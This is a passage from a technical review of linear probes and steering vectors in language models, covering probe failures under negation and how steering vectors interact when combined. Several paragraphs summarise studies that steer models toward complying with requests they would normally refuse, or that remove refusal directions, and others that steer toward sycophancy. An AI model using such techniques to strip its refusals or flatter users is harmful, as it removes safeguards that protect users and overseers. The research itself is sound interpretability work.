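Several standard checks would have missed the failure under negation. Held-out accuracy was close to perfect. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and these probes had an AUROC of 0.50–0.58, compared with 1.0 for the pretrained model. This is good evidence that the pretrained model had learned something relevant to the statements, but a probe for whether a city and a country match would pass the same test. Agreement between different kinds of probe would not rule out the failure either, because they all learn from the same ambiguous examples.

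The direct check is to test the probe on all four combinations of the concept and whatever else might change, and report each condition separately. An AUROC well below 0.5 should count as a reversal, because an uninformative probe would score about 0.5. Training a second probe on the new condition helps identify the cause. If the second probe works, as it did for Laubrock, the information is still linearly readable and the first probe learned the wrong direction.

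A researcher can't test every combination of many changes, but testing each change on its own still gives useful information. If the interactions involve only two concepts at a time and their vectors are at right angles, the drops in score add up. In the example with ten weak interactions, the score starts at 3.5 and each change lowers it by 0.5, so seven changes should reduce it to zero. Small drops are therefore worth recording even when accuracy stays at 100%.

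Running the same tests at every layer can remedy failures caused by layer choice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the layer with the best accuracy on affirmative statements would not have helped, because the probe was already almost perfect from layer 4. Testing on negated statements would have shown that layers 4 to 10 were unsuitable.

Wording can also make a probe look better or worse than it is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes training a simple classifier on the words alone and testing it on the same new dataset as the probe. The classifier's accuracy is a floor against which to compare the probe's. For probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested on negated statements about translations, the floor was 50%. The probes reached 96% in Llama-2-13B and 99% in Llama-2-70B, so wording does not explain their success.

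The same comparison shows that probes can also get answers backwards on statements without "not". Probes trained on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers were right on only 7% of "smaller than" statements in the 13B model, and on 55% in the 70B model. The classifier that used only words scored 0%, probably because it had learned that a high first number and a low second number make a statement true, which is wrong for "smaller than". The 13B probe would make similar errors if it relied mostly on the same cue.

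A probe can rank statements well and still work poorly as an alarm. In *Social Priors*, the direction trained on both kinds of statement had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new statements across 15 models. But when the threshold was set so that only 1% of false statements counted as true, it recognised only half of the true ones. Researchers should therefore test their chosen threshold on each kind of input, especially when the inputs include both "and" and "or".

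A test of superposition should hold out combinations of concepts as well as individual examples. In the sarcasm example, the probe would have classified every new text from the five training combinations correctly, but a single sarcastic text about sport would have revealed the error. Measuring the interaction term would not have helped, because that term was zero.

When no labels are available for the new condition, a researcher can at least check whether the inputs resemble the training data. A second probe can detect "not" almost perfectly, so it could flag negated statements as unlike the first probe's training data, but it can't show whether the first probe is wrong about them. Comparing the first probe with the model's own answers is less reliable. In the OLMo 2 base model, the probe and the answers ranked negated statements in opposite directions, which would have revealed a problem,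 but in the Apertus base model both ranked them backwards, so the comparison would have missed it.

All these checks depend on knowing what might change. Lampinen and colleagues included "opposite day" examples in their probe's training data, but the probe still reversed in conversations like the one about chakras, which the data did not cover.

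## Do steering vectors still work when concepts interact?

Unlike a probe, which only reads a network's activations, a steering vector changes what the network does. People who use steering vectors usually assume that a vector has the same effect in every context, so a vector for formal language should work on emails as well as on poems. They also usually assume that they can sum vectors, so adding the vectors for "formal" and "brief" should make text both formal and brief.

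Write F(h) for how strongly the output shows some behaviour when the representation at the steered layer is h. Adding a vector u changes this by F(h + u) − F(h), and the effect is the same in every context if this difference doesn't depend on h. If we also add v, the interaction term is

F(h + u + v) − F(h + u) − F(h + v) + F(h)

This is zero if v has the same effect with and without u. Adding another steering vector changes the context, so summing works whenever each vector's effect is the same in every context. F includes all the later layers, so both assumptions can fail even if the representation is an exact sum.

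### One vector in many contexts

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the first assumption in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour. Braun computed each steering vector the usual way, as the average difference between the representations with the two answers, using 250 questions. On new questions, steering raised the intended answer's score relative to the other answer's on average, but lowered it for 29–43% of questions, depending on the wording of the training prompts. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

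Two geometric measures of a behaviour correlated significantly with the average steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. The first is the cosine between each question's difference vector and the steering vector, which would always be 1 if the behaviour added the same vector to every question. Individual difference vectors were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the difference vectors for a given behaviour have similar lengths, the average cosines are about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The second measure is how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

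Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to represent some behaviours. But low cosines can also occur when the concepts add exactly. Some of the questions have the letters A and B as answers, so a question's difference may be b + t or b − t, where b is the behaviour and t is the difference between the letters. If the two letters are balanced, the average difference is b, and if t is also at right angles to b and 1.7 times as long, every difference has a cosine of only about 0.5 with that average. If the letters aren't balanced, the steering vector contains some of t and pushes the model towards one letter, say A, in every question. The push is always the same, but it counts as a success when A shows the behaviour and as a failure when B does. An earlier study by Tan and co-workers attributed much of the variation between questions to a bias of this kind. Computing the cosines separately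 for each letter would show how much of the disagreement remains once this bias is removed.

Better training prompts didn't make steering reliable. Vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet on average they worked about equally well, and mostly on the same behaviours. Braun therefore attributes the unreliability to how the model represents the behaviour. However, vectors that did equally well on a set of questions often succeeded on different ones, so the choice of vector still affects individual answers.

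Steering can also fail when the differences between representations are consistent. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" changed most questions' representations in nearly the same way, but subtracting this shared change often failed to restore the original answer. A vector's length doesn't reliably predict how well it steers. In Braun's data, longer steering vectors tended to work better, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering quality across 50 behaviours.

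A steering vector also has to point in a direction that the rest of the network uses. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied vectors that push a language model towards a particular next word. Billa used the logit lens, which converts an earlier layer's representation into word scores as if the network ended there, and measured how often the right answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest rate at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91 in five models.

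Billa distinguishes three cases:

- Even a nonlinear probe can't recover the answer from the layer, so steering there can't work.
- A nonlinear probe can recover it but the logit lens can't. The information is present, but a vector made from average differences has no useful effect.
- The logit lens can recover the answer, and steering usually works.

For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a nonlinear probe was right 91% of the time at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the logit lens was never right before layer 18. A linear probe classified answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. In another test, Billa added a vector for "Paris" as the model continued "Big Ben is located in". Adding it at layer 22 made the model continue with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

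Parity and gender were exceptions, because the logit lens worked moderately well for them but steering hardly did. The parity vector did not promote "odd", which ranked only 13,440th among the words it favoured. The gender vector did promote "she", and Billa suggests that steering had little room to improve on this because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the probability could still have more than doubled.

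The high correlations partly reflect concepts that scored close to zero on both measures. Without these, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, although it stayed at 0.84 or above in three others. The correlation was 0.18, and not significant, when the concepts differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, as they would in practice. In the successful cases, the best layer for steering was close to the output, where few nonlinear layers remain to make the effect depend on context. Refusal could be steered from the middle of a small Llama model, so Billa's results on single words may not apply to broader behaviours.

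Some vectors have opposite effects on different inputs of the same kind. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that trying to steer a model towards correct answers on 512 arithmetic problems fixed some answers and made others worse. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers but mainly increased the number that got worse.

A steering vector's effect can also change with the task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions, then used them on emails and summaries. Many had much less effect there, particularly in summaries, while the vector for writing like a tweet had more. The researchers used different judges and scales for the two settings, so the size of these changes is uncertain. Rhyme was among the hardest styles to produce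 even on the original questions. It matters mainly at the ends of lines, but a steering vector acts equally on every word.

### Two traits at once

Subbiah and colleagues also tried several ways of combining two style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the text from 0 to 100 for the strength of each style and for coherence. The loss is the drop in the average style score compared with steering for one style at a time.

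| Method | Loss, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Loss, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add each vector at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

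The smallest loss was 15.7 points from a starting score of about 72, or more than a fifth, though Subbiah and colleagues describe it as a reduction of at least 15%. One style also often dominated. With the last method in the table, for example, the first style averaged 63 in Qwen and the second 50. With four styles, most methods produced little or none of what the researchers wanted.

Part of this loss probably comes from the vectors' combined strength. The researchers had tuned each vector to give as much of its style as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Two vectors that each bring coherence close to this limit could easily push it below 75 together, even if their directions are unrelated. The equal-length vectors were probably weaker, which would explain why their text was more coherent. Averaging also halves each vector's contribution when the number of styles rises from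 two to four.

The loss can also include each vector's ordinary side effects. If the brevity vector alone makes text less formal, it will also do so when we add it to the formality vector, and the two effects may sum exactly. To find the interaction, we would also need to measure each vector's effect on the other style, which the table doesn't include.

### When the vectors overlap

In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) attribute the trouble with adding steering vectors to their lengths and the angles between them. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it could easily dominate a sum. At layer 14, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46.

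If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of c, their sum extends a distance of 1 + c along each of them. For "concise" and "expert", this is 0.55, so each vector cancels almost half of the other's push. For "casual" and "empathetic", it is 1.46, so each push is almost half again as strong as intended. If the rest of the network responded linearly, the effects would still add up, and multiplying the first pair by 1.8 and the second by 0.7 would restore the intended strength.

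The angle between two vectors also doesn't reliably predict the side effects of steering with them. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.601 between the vectors for "nervous" and "careless". Steering with the "nervous" vector also made the model more careless, but this effect was only 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

ORBIT replaces addition with rotation. It finds the small subspace that contains the trait directions and leaves the rest of the representation unchanged. For each word, it adds up the directions of the traits that have a negative component, giving more weight to the more negative ones. It then rotates the part of the representation inside the subspace to point along this sum, without changing its length. For example, if two trait directions are at right angles and the word's components along them are (−3, −4), the rotation changes these to (3, 4).

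The target is a sum of trait directions, so opposed traits still partly cancel. With equal weights and a cosine of −0.45 between the traits, the target has a cosine of 0.52 with each trait, compared with 0.71 if the traits are at right angles. The method can also add a vector after the rotation. On pairs of personality traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the average trait score was about 1.7 out of 10 without steering, 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with the extra vector at its standard strength, so more than half of the improvement came from addition.

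In most tests, ORBIT still gave higher trait scores than ordinary addition, with similar or better coherence. But ORBIT acts at every layer, while ordinary addition adds its vectors at only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotating. Separate rotations for each trait worked much less well. When the targets were empathy and sycophancy, separate rotations left sycophancy at about 2 out of 10, while ORBIT raised it to 3.4.

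Another option is to remove the overlap from the vectors before adding them. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that this reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), making all the personality vectors orthogonal substantially weakened steering, perhaps because the overlap between two traits' vectors helps produce both traits.

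The problem may lie in the training examples. For warmth and sycophancy, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* found hardly any examples whose representations were warm without being sycophantic. Adjusting the two vectors cannot show what the missing examples would have looked like.

### Why right angles are not enough

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with plain addition. They steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters towards another language, shorter answers, and compliance with requests the models would normally refuse. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, about a fifth of the way through the network for language and just under halfway for the other two. Steering for language and compliance together worked better than asking for both in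 the prompt, and so did steering for all three. Steering for language and brevity together generally worked worse than prompting.

The vectors for these three attributes were nearly at right angles. Kang and colleagues suggest that this may be necessary for addition to work, although they call the evidence preliminary. They note that the vectors for language and brevity overlap slightly in late layers, but they added both vectors well before those layers, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the weaker result. The choice of baseline may explain more, because prompting is a weak baseline when a model refuses the request anyway but is quite good at getting short answers in German.

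It's also unclear how much the choice of layers contributed. In the test with all three attributes, brevity and compliance shared a layer. Subbiah and colleagues also added each vector at its own best layer and still lost 19–27 points, though they considered only layers 16 and 20. Using separate layers can cause problems. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate the later vector from unsteered activations, but the earlier vector has changed the activations by the time they add the later one.

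Two steering vectors at right angles can still interact because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the steered layer has two activations x and y, both starting at 0, and we can add u = (1,0) and v = (0,1). A later neuron that outputs max(0, x + y − 1) gives 0 with either vector alone and 1 with both. Another neuron, max(0, x − y), gives 1 with u alone but 0 with both, so adding v cancels the effect of u.

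Normalisation can have a similar effect. Language models usually rescale the representation to a standard length before each attention and MLP layer, so adding a long vector can weaken the effect of a shorter one without pointing against it. For example, if the original representation has length 3 and we add a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, the total has length 5, and the vector's share is 4/5 = 0.8. If we then add another vector of length 12 at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13, and the first vector's share falls to 4/13 ≈ 0.31.

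*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) proves that changing one concept causes only limited errors in the output when the concept vectors are almost orthogonal. This supports orthogonality as a way to reduce interference from overlap. But the theorem assumes that the representation is an exact sum of concept vectors, so it does not cover representations in which concepts interact.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found two orthogonal directions that both influence whether a model refuses a request. Removing either one from the activations reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter criterion than orthogonality, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leaves the other's cosine similarity with the representation unchanged at every layer.

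Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that nearly satisfy this criterion, each of which affected refusal by itself. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, with diminishing returns after four. This is good evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single direction. But they searched for directions that met the criterion at the last position of a particular kind of prompt, so these directions could still interact elsewhere. The criterion also doesn't guarantee that the effects on behaviour add up. If a model refuses whenever the total of two signals passes a threshold, removing one signal may have no effect unless we also remove the other.

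*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) tests independence differently, by steering with one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 10, then swapping them. The order made less difference than it did for an average pair of random directions (0.719 compared with 0.915), which the paper takes as a sign that the two are functionally independent. However, about 8% of random pairs depended on order even less, so the result isn't unusual. Swapping also changes the layer at which each direction acts, which could alter the output even if the two didn't interact.

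### Visible and silent failures

Steering can make text incoherent, which users can usually see but automatic scores don't always reflect. When Ghasemi and colleagues added vectors for humour and sycophancy to Llama-3.1-8B, the trait score was highest at layer 16, so choosing by that score alone would have selected the layer with the worst text. Coherence there had fallen to 50 out of 100, and the text was largely gibberish.

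Losing one of the traits is harder to notice, because the text can still read well. In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, the most coherent text, with a score of 97, also had the largest loss of style. An average score can hide the loss too. When Ghasemi and colleagues used addition to steer Llama-3.2-3B towards three tones, the average tone score rose from 5.22 to 5.49, but the tone that did worst fell by about a point. The table shows the change in the worst-performing target, on a scale from 0 to 10:

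| Llama-3.2-3B | Addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Two tones | −0.08 | +0.29 |
| Three tones | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Two personality traits | +0.41 | +0.93 |
| Three personality traits | −0.14 | +0.24 |

Ghasemi and colleagues say that ORBIT improves even the weakest attribute, but with three tones it does no better than addition. Their main measure for this problem, geometric gain, is positive only if every target improves, and ORBIT's gain with three tones was just +0.02. Kang and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is low whenever any score is low. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25.

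Steering can also change behaviour unintentionally. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found the largest side effects in social behaviour and moral judgment, where its measure exceeded 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5% for other models. Steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models, and reducing one kind of bias could make another worse. Reasoning hardly changed, so a standard reasoning test would have missed these side effects. Wollschläger and colleagues similarly found that removing the usual refusal direction lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 3–8 points in seven models, although earlier work had found little effect on most other benchmarks.

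In image models, an edited vector can likewise satisfy the probes for the intended objects and still be closest to the wrong scene.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a systematic way to look for unintended changes. For each steering vector, the researchers first find how strongly they can apply it without damaging the text, then measure how 67 behaviours respond as the strength increases within that range. This gives a table with one row of side effects for each vector. We could also use the table to test whether the effects of vectors add up. If vectors don't interact, the sum of two rows should predict the side effects of applying both.

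Each entry in such a table is an average, so the table can still hide differences between contexts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) therefore measures how consistently a vector changes the model's word scores across contexts. One version of the measure penalises effects in opposite directions, but the main evaluation uses a version that ignores the sign. Under that version, a vector could count as perfectly stable even if it promoted a word in three-quarters of contexts and suppressed it in the rest.
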